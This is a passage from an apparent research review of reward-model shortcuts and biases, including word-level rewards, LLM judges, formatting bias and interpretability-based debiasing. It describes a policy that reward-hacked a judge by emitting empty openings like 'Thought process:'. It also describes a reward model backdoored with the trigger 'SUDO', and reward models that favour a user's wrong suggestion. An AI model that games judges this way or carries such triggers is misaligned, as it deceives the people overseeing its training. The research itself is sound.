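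A low score for a group's name isn't enough to establish such a penalty, because the name of any group of people is an odd reply to the question. "Pathologist" is an odd reply too, and it also scored near the bottom in the Gemma model. Asking for the *worst* thing ever gives a little more evidence, since a reward model that simply treated a group as bad should score its name highly there. In the search for short strings, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, which fits a penalty on the word regardless of the question. But a low score is correct for the second question, since calling a religious group the worst thing ever would be offensive. A cleaner test would put the names of different groups into the same neutral sentence and compare the rewards.

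### Comparison with people's rankings

For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things with Wikipedia pages, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. The site ranks more than 7,000 things based on 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 visitors. The researchers had the ten reward models score the same things as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

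Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and people (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two reward models. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a reward model agrees with the human ranking on about 65% of pairs and with another reward model on about 78%.

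People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320th. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and the book title *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in ArmoRM. "Black people" ranked about 200th among people and 6,591st on average among the models. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, while most models ranked it much higher.

The figure of 0.55 is easier to interpret. It means that the models order more than a fifth of the pairs differently, even though they were given the same question and the same list, and all do well on RewardBench. Two reward models with similar benchmark scores can evidently rate single words quite differently.

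The figure of 0.29 is harder to judge. Visitors to the site see pictures, answer a vaguer question than the one given to the reward models, and aren't a representative sample of people. The data also don't identify individual visitors, so one can't calculate how closely two groups of people would agree with each other. If that agreement were 0.4, 0.29 would be quite good.

### Do commoner words score higher?

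Christian and colleagues also tested whether a word's reward depends on how often it occurs in English. For each reward model, they fitted a straight line predicting a word's reward from the logarithm of its frequency. A positive slope means that more common words tend to score higher. They did this for "greatest thing ever", and again with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

Such a slope could arise for an innocent reason. Positive words tend to be commoner in English than negative ones, and positive words are better answers to a question about the best thing ever. To allow for this, the researchers added a rating of each word's sentiment to the prediction:

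$$r(w) = a + b \ln f(w) + c\, s(w)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the word's frequency, $s(w)$ is its sentiment, and the slope $b$ now compares words of equal sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive slope.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

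Sentiment seems to account for most of the effect with "best". It can't account for the effect with "worst", where positive words are bad answers. Because positive words are common, they should lower the slope there, and the count does rise slightly once the regression controls for sentiment. The eight models in the bottom row are therefore the best evidence that frequency, or something closely tied to it, affects the reward.

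Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They suspect it comes from the base model, which learned to predict likely words and so gives common words a higher probability.

But the counts are a crude measure. With enough words in the regression, even a tiny slope can be significant. The rewards for "best" and "greatest" are highly correlated, yet the counts after the control are 2 and 5, so several models probably lie close to the threshold. The ten tests also aren't independent, since the models share two families of base models and six of them come from two developers.

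It is also unclear whether a positive slope is a fault. The paper's abstract calls it "overvaluation of more frequent tokens", but that requires knowing what scores the words should get. Many people might well prefer "war" to "pestilence" as a one-word answer for the worst thing ever. Rare words are more likely to be obscure or technical, which can make them worse answers. Running the same regression on the human ranking from EloEverything would show whether people's choices have a similar slope. Until someone does that, the result shows only that common words tend to score higher in some conditions, not that reward models use frequency as a shortcut.

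### Words of agency and words of communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" in the two models from the same developer is part of a wider pattern. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using word lists from psychology. The lists distinguish words of agency, which concern a person's own goals, from words of communion, which concern relationships with others. The researchers scored these words with the same ten reward models under 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

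For the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" and "relationships" higher. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts. A fixed bonus for each word would not produce this reversal, so it suggests that the reward models were responding to the words' meanings in relation to the question.

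The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both Llama-based and Gemma-based models tended to favor communion words over agency words, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in Llama-based models, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models.

To find the source, the researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two language models without reward training, gave to 82 of the words. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, as in the reward models. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

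They then compared the two models across all shared tokens, without choosing words in advance. The difference in log-probability between two language models has the same form as the implicit reward from DPO, with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained one. The raw difference is not very useful here, because the largest differences can come from junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

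$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A word with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$ has a weighted score of −0.35. A token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a log-ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is only a few billionths.

For "the greatest thing ever", the token "Freedom" had the highest weighted score, at 0.50. "Love" came second from last, at −0.39, just above the marker for bold type. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

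This doesn't show that word probabilities directly determine the rewards. An explicit reward model no longer has the layer that computes those probabilities, so the probabilities and the rewards could both reflect how the base model represents these words. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

### How much preference data it takes to reduce the difference

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the two models' rankings of agency and communion words differed most at the start. The preference data reduced this difference over roughly the first third of training but did not eliminate it, and it then stayed about the same. During training, the Llama model's scores rose for communion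 words such as "families", and the Gemma model's rose for agency words such as "choice".

The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the difference, and they estimate that overcoming it takes around 100,000 pairs or more. By that estimate, the Skywork dataset is somewhat too small, although developers have used it for several leading reward models.

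Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough for other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and its difference from the Llama one persisted at 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, that difference didn't narrow. Two public reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, still differed after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

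These experiments used an efficient form of training, low-rank adaptation, which makes only a restricted kind of change to a model's weights. Training all the weights might remove the bias with less data. Still, the two models had the same data and settings, so the base model is the most likely cause of the difference. (Gemma and Llama also differ in size and in how they divide text into tokens, but those are properties of the base models too.)

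An inherited bias of this type isn't quite a shortcut. A shortcut predicts the preference labels in training, whereas a bias toward "freedom" over "love" could survive even if it is unrelated to the labels, and neither word is a wrong answer. But the bias causes a similar problem for anyone who uses the reward to measure what people prefer, because part of the score doesn't come from people's choices.

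### Judges that accept empty answers

Generative reward models, which give their verdict in words, can accept empty phrases as correct answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw each question, the model's answer and a correct reference answer, and was meant to reply "YES" if the answers matched. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of its answers to new questions consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

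Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten answers of this type: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five test sets, three of them in mathematics. None of these answers solves anything, so every "YES" is a false positive. The researchers had even told the general-purpose judges to reply "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

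The table shows each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any combination of answer and test set. The last column shows the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of real answers.

| Judge | Average false positives (%) | Worst case (%) | Accuracy on real answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
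| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 |

The last two are versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained as judges. The rates behind these averages differ widely between test sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers in a set of general questions, but 28.2% in a set of competition mathematics problems.

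These errors have at least two patterns. Averaged over the five test sets, Llama-3-70B accepted a blank space 87% of the time and "Thought process:" 83% of the time. The stock opening did not raise the acceptance rate; this judge often output "YES" even when there was no answer. GPT-4o accepted a comma only 1% of the time but accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 35% of the time, so its verdict depended on the words, as expected from a token-level shortcut.

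Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the answer they are supposed to mark. To test this, the researchers removed the question from the request. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on GSM8K's school-level problems fell from 87.6% to zero, which supports the explanation for mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must also be another cause. Removing the question isn't always practical, since a judge may need it to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

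Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### A remedy, and newer judges

The researchers then trained judges on examples of empty openings. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments "NO". A typical fragment lists which averages of some students' donations are needed but doesn't calculate any. They added the fragments to 160,000 existing marked answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers, although none of the ten test phrases had appeared in the added examples. It agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did.

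But most of that improvement came from ordinary training. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model but was trained only on the 160,000 marked answers, had a rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors, mainly on NaturalReasoning.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in automatic marking. They note that Zhao and colleagues tested their remedy only on fixed answers, not while a policy was training against the judge. They also describe experiments in which Li tested a similar remedy during training. Without it, policies collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly to answers with no content. Training the judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31% of the time.

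The commercial judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may not make the same errors at the same rates. The survey, which appeared in October 2026, still quotes the 2025 figures. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), a related test that includes newer models, measured how often 22 language models misapplied the rules of a role-playing game when a request came with rhetorical wording. GPT-5.5 failed 7.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 3.1%, both better than their predecessors, but GPT-5.4 (18.2%) had done worse than GPT-5 (14.3%). The test used persuasive wording rather than empty answers, so these results suggest only that newer judges aren't automatically more robust.

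Gupta and Joshi also report that, in experiments by Huang and colleagues, simple patterns fooled generative judges up to 78% of the time, while discriminative judges, which output a score, remained robust. But discriminative models have weaknesses too. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that leading reward models can score some meaningless text above good reference answers, although they give random strings of tokens low scores.

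### Do these scores carry over to ordinary answers?

Reward models are trained on whole replies to real requests. A code fragment given as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever is nothing like those replies, so its score may be close to arbitrary and may not reflect any preference. Real words are a fairer test, at least when the question asks for one word.

Even so, the reward for a word alone doesn't determine what the word adds to a paragraph, because in both explicit and implicit reward models a word's effect depends on the text around it. "Freedom" may add much more or much less to the reward as the first word of an answer than in the tenth sentence.

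Christian and colleagues also searched for longer strings, and they present the results as early evidence that the single-word patterns generalise. Code fragments again scored low, and words such as "love" again scored high. But the researchers were looking for extreme scores, and they found strings that a person or a policy would not normally write. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The researchers say it remains unclear how their findings relate to RLHF.

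Counterfactual pairs could show whether each effect also appears in ordinary answers. To test word frequency, researchers could replace "begin" with "commence" in ordinary answers and see whether the reward falls. To test agency and communion, they could write two equally good pieces of careers advice, one stressing independence and the other teamwork, and compare the scores from Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Rewards for individual words can matter in ordinary answers, as OpenAI's reward for creature words did. Researchers can also look inside a reward model for features tied to particular words. The rankings of isolated words are most useful for suggesting which words to test.

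In the table of judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 4 Sonnet were almost equally accurate on real answers (94.3% and 95.0%), although one accepted five times as many empty answers as the other. A judge can therefore do badly on empty answers and still mark ordinary ones well. Zhao and colleagues tested each phrase only by itself, so their results don't show that adding "Thought process:" to a wrong solution makes a judge more likely to accept it. Li came closer to testing this by appending realistic tokens to answers. False-positive rates were then between 27.5% and 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for judges based on Qwen or Gemma. Measuring how much the tokens contributed would require the rates for the same answers without them.

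If a judge tends to approve empty answers, the harm depends on how developers use it. In best-of-n selection, this tendency does harm only if a candidate is empty, and an ordinary policy rarely writes empty answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy needs to produce a few empty answers by chance, and each "YES" from the judge then makes it more likely to produce another.

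## Tracing shortcuts to preference data and internal features

Rewriting an answer can show that a reward model is sensitive to a cue, but not where the sensitivity came from or how the model computes it. Researchers have traced its origin by adding preference pairs to the training data, holding pairs out, or counting what the pairs contain. They have studied the computation by removing parts of a reward model's hidden representation and measuring how the reward changed.

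### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave reward models a preference for bold type or lists. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, the chat dataset Razin and colleagues also used, and removed those containing the format being tested. They added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 similar pairs per format. A model that ignored the format would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

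| Pairs added | Prefers bold version (%) | Prefers list version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list together | 83.0 | 80.0 |

UltraFeedback supplied 71,600 pairs before the deletions. If the percentages refer to that number, about 100 added pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and about 500 raised the preference for bold type by 30 points.

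Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deleting every pair with bold type does not fully remove the bias, because the first model in the table still preferred bold 57.5% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error with 200 test pairs is about 7 points and another model they trained after a similar deletion preferred bold 49% of the time.

The added pairs probably have more influence than the same number of ordinary pairs would. In the update formula for an explicit reward model, a training pair moves the weights along the difference between the two answers' representations. That difference combines content, tone, length and much else for two ordinary answers, but it is almost entirely format for the added pairs, so hundreds of them move the weights in the same direction. The deletions also removed any pairs in which a formatted answer lost, so little in the remaining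 data moved the weights the other way. Five hundred such pairs might have less effect in a dataset with thousands of lists among both the preferred and the rejected answers.

Ordinary datasets have smaller imbalances. In one collection of 700,000 pairs, 2.15% of the chosen answers and 1.89% of the rejected ones contained links, while exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected answers (15.9% against 15.4%). FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, matched the data in both cases, preferring the version with a link 64.5% of the time and the version with an exclamation mark only 28.5% of the time. But Zephyr, an implicit reward model, preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were more common in the rejected answers of its training set (24.0% against 22.5%). Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's result as consistent with its data, but these counts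 show the opposite. Simple counts therefore don't reliably predict what a reward model will favour.

The researchers then used their biased reward models to select and train on answers. Biased pairs made up 1.4% to 2.1% of these models' training data, more than the "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract. In best-of-n selection with the model biased towards both bold type and lists, the share of winning answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

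Before DPO, the policy used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. Ordinary DPO, with pairs ranked by the biased reward model, raised these shares to 4.2% and 44.8%. Iterative DPO, which collects and ranks new answers from the policy in each round, raised them to 26.9% and 55.6%. The policy thus used both formats more when it could keep finding new answers that the reward model scored highly.

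It is less clear how much of this came from the added pairs. An earlier iterative DPO model, which started from the same policy but used an ordinary reward model, put bold type in 41.5% of its answers. That reward model was trained on a larger dataset, so the two runs aren't a controlled comparison. Still, a policy can evidently pick up the habit without anyone adding pairs to encourage it.

### Which pairs a reward model has to memorise

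A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorised that pair. Counterfactual memorisation distinguishes the two by comparing many models trained on subsets of the data that include the pair with many trained on subsets that leave it out. The measure comes from research on text generation, where *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used it to filter out common knowledge, such as Paris being a city in France, and find the rare details that a model had learned from particular documents.

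Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied it to preference pairs. For each pair, they calculated

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}] - \mathbb{E}[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

where $P(y^+ \succ y^-)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. Suppose this probability averages 0.95 in models that trained on a pair. If it is 0.90 in the other models, memorisation is only 0.05, because models can rank the pair from what they learned elsewhere. If it is 0.30 in the others, memorisation is 0.65. A pair with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50 also has a memorisation of 0.05, so one has to look at both terms as well as the difference.

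The researchers trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, starting from Llama 3.2 1B. The datasets were PRISM (about 58,000 pairs), the source of the South African example, and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs in English). They left each person's pairs out of five of the 25 training sets. Accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass through the data, but the researchers trained for three because they wanted to see memorisation. They then trained a small neural network to predict the terms of the formula from features of each pair, such as length, politeness, refusals and who wrote the answers. The table shows how much some groups of features contributed to the network's predictions for PRISM. Larger numbers mean more influence.

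| Features | Probability when in training | Probability when held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the person preferred the chosen answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. The reward models tended to favour the longer, more complex answer in a pair they had not seen, and had to memorise pairs where a person chose the shorter one. In PRISM, the chosen answer in the most heavily memorised pairs was often very brief, sometimes a single word. The reward models also favoured answers that complied with a request, and had to memorise pairs where the person preferred a refusal.

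Pairs that follow a shortcut have low memorisation because the shortcut already ranks them correctly, while pairs that break it have high memorisation. But a careless or mistaken choice would also have high memorisation, since no sensible rule predicts it. High memorisation alone therefore doesn't show whether a person rightly preferred a short answer or clicked the wrong button.

PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models ranked those language models much as people did, with a Kendall's $\tau$ above 0.8. This agreement also has more than one possible explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models associate each language model's writing habits with quality. Those habits would be a useful guide to quality within PRISM but a poor one for a policy that copied a good model's style without its knowledge. However, better language models also write answers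 that are better in substance, so a reward model that judged only substance would produce a similar ranking.

In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote every answer, the reward models performed poorly on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models memorised how the data was collected. But the models were not given anyone's education or recruitment date, and the group's preferences may have been different or harder to predict.

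Verhoeven and colleagues argue that reward models memorise easy pairs needlessly, because pairs with a strong human preference were among the most memorised. For PRISM, this pattern is partly a result of the experiment's design, since the training loss included a term based on preference strength. They found the same pattern in Community Alignment without such a term, but had to estimate preference strength from different people's choices on the same prompt.

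The PRISM results were similar in a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter base model. The researchers describe all these links as associations, not causes. The experiment controlled which pairs a model saw, but not whether those pairs contained a given cue.

### Measuring intended and unintended features

A dataset's effect on a reward model is easier to interpret if one can compare the same model before and after training on that dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by comparing two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets about writing and answering questions, and the other was trained on those three plus Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

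GPT-4 Turbo labelled each HH-RLHF answer for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", which a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted the equation

$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant shared by the two answers in pair $i$. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, estimates how much higher the reward is for an answer with the feature than for one without it, if the other labels are the same.

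The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale where rewards range from roughly −8 to 6. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF thus seems to have strengthened an intended feature and weakened but not eliminated an unintended one.

These labels don't separate meaning from wording, though. An answer that GPT-4 Turbo calls harmless will often begin with an apology or contain a stock refusal. If the reward model had learned only to reward "I'm sorry", harmlessness could still have a large imprint. Rewarding eloquence isn't obviously a shortcut, since people may reasonably prefer a well-written answer.

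The later model still gave the rejected answer a higher reward in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but faulty human labels may cause many of these disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo found no overall difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. When it preferred one answer, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also did, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did.

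In a further test, Mistral 7B rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no statistically significant effect, which suggests that the imprint of eloquence may partly reflect other qualities of eloquent answers.

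### Removing a direction from the representation

A reward model may not use a feature that correlates with its reward. One can test whether it does by removing the feature from the model's representation of an answer and recomputing the reward. This is simplest if the feature corresponds to a single direction in representation space, such as one along which answers get longer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found such directions by comparing averages. For length, they had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. They averaged the reward model's final representations of the long versions, subtracted the average for the short versions, and scaled the result to length 1. Call it $p$. Null-space projection removes the part of an answer's representation $h$ that lies along $p$:

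$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \langle p, h \rangle\, p$$

If the reward is $\langle u, h \rangle$, as in a standard explicit reward model, the new reward is

$$\langle u, h_{\text{null}} \rangle = \langle u, h \rangle - \langle p, h \rangle \langle u, p \rangle$$

The reward changes only if $\langle u, p \rangle$ is nonzero, meaning that the model's weights $u$ have a component along the direction $p$. The correction is equivalent to replacing $u$ with $u - \langle u, p \rangle\, p$, so it needs no retraining.

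Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first tracking correctness and the second tracking length, and the weights are $(1, 0.5)$. A correct short answer at $(1, 0.2)$ gets a reward of 1.1, and a wrong long one at $(0.4, 2)$ gets 1.4. If $p$ is exactly the length direction, $(0, 1)$, projection changes the rewards to 1.0 and 0.4, so the correct answer scores higher.

If the estimated direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, because the longer examples also happened to be more correct, the weights become $(0.4, -0.3)$. The reward model then penalises length and gives correctness less than half its previous weight. Projection therefore works well only if the examples isolate the bias and the model represents it separately from quality.

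### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues tested three recent reward models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The OpenAssistant model favoured padded solutions. Several of the newer ones penalised them, so that a wrong answer could score higher than a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

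Projection narrowed the gap in both directions and also worked on other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between reward and length in the OpenAssistant model from 0.61 to 0.07. In best-of-64 selection on new mathematics problems, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same problem from 0.076 to 0.007, while the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

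For uncertainty, the examples differed only in whether an answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because the models often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Projection reduced the penalty in all five models. The cue in this test is clearly token-level, although readers also get information from hedging.

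A second test shows why removing a cue completely can be a mistake. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence when they were right. After projection, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The removed direction seems to have been mostly noise for the first model but useful information for the second. Removing only half of it preserved the second model's correlation.

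The reward models also preferred answer options in certain positions, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions. Projection significantly reduced this preference in three of the five models.

None of these corrections reduced general accuracy by much. The models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any correction and 69.3% with all three together. The paper's formal test only ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

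### Agreement with the user, and the style of particular models

Projection did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement either made them agree less with users who were right as well or had other drawbacks. This resembles the tilted direction in the example above, because agreeing with a user is often a sign of a good answer.

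They also looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models $m$, they measured how probable it found an answer, compared with the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\ln P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname{median}_{m' \neq m} \frac{\ln P_{m'}(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

A high value means the answer is unusually typical of model $m$. Subtracting the median matters because an ordinary, fluent answer is probable under every model. Over 4,800 answers, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, depending on the reward model. For some language models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4 to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards.

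Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by style. As with PRISM, the correlation could partly come from quality, because answers typical of a stronger model may be better. They argue that projecting out a single direction can't remove this sensitivity, since it depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content. If they are right, a bias can be hard to project out even when it doesn't concern meaning. A model's style consists of its choice of tokens, yet it seems harder to isolate than a simple cue such as length.

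### Sparse autoencoders

Comparing averages to find a direction requires knowing which bias to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal representation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, and can then turn the feature off to see how the reward changes.

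Riggs (2024) examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, in the forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. Riggs used sparse autoencoders to extract 32,000 features from each of six layers. To save time, Riggs estimated every feature's effect on the reward, then measured the actual effects of only the 300 most promising features by removing them one at a time. The search used the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps.

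One feature was active on "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of a chosen answer by 1.23, from 4.79 to 6.02, and did not affect the rejected answer. That increase is about the size of the model's average gap between chosen and rejected answers, which was between 1.0 and 1.4. But this was one of the examples on which the feature had the largest effect.

Other features responded to web addresses, repeated text and polite phrases. Adding an unprompted "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its reward. Admitting an error and telling the user "You're right" raised it even more. But a made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

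Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the reward gap. Removing four features for thanks and politeness returned the reward to that of the plain answer in only two of the 14 versions tested. Removing five features for parts of web addresses did not eliminate the penalty for these addresses. Riggs reports that some reward differences remained unexplained but does not estimate their overall share. The remaining effect could come from features in other layers, features the autoencoder missed, or other differences between the texts, such as punctuation.

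The prompts were also artificial. In HH-RLHF, the assistant presumably says "No problem" after a user thanks it. A reward model can behave oddly on text unlike its training data without relying on the same cue in normal answers.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a more systematic test of four reward models, including two recent ones from Skywork. The researchers took pairs of answers that a model ranked correctly and changed them until the ranking reversed. In one version, GPT-4o reworded the tokens the reward was most sensitive to. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one.

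A classifier distinguished the altered pairs from the originals much more accurately when it used sparse autoencoder features instead of the raw representation. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, its accuracy on reworded harmlessness pairs was 94.6% with the features and 50.9% with the raw representation. This shows that the features reflect the rewording, but the classifier might be detecting GPT-4o's writing style and not the cause of the reversal. A better test would compare reworded pairs that reversed the ranking with reworded pairs that did not.

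Turning features off gives more direct evidence. The researchers suppressed the features that the changes had activated most. In the same Skywork model, this restored the right ranking for 29.5% of the reworded pairs and 25.2% of the pairs with added phrases. The test included only pairs whose rankings the changes had reversed, so the starting point was 0%. Suppression also made the model misrank about 15% of the original pairs. The selected features therefore account for some of the reversals, but at least 70% remained.

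A second method learns a correction from the features and adds it to the reward. It recovered 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the reworded pairs. Because the correction is a new part of the reward, its success shows that the features contain enough information to detect the phrases, not that the original reward model relied on those features.

Not every reversal is a fault. An added warning that an answer may be harmful makes a claim about the answer, as do the "# bad" comments in *reWordBench*. In one published example of rewording, advice to someone who drinks when stressed originally begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and the reworded version begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The facts are the same, but the reworded version is more flippant, and a person might rate it lower.

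The method does work for a cue that is definitely illegitimate. One of the reward models was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reversed the model's preferences. Suppressing the selected features restored the right ranking in 95.1% of the affected harmlessness pairs, compared with 0.8% for a similar method applied to the raw representation. A single planted token probably activates a few distinct features, whereas a paraphrase slightly changes many.

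### Linking the data to the features

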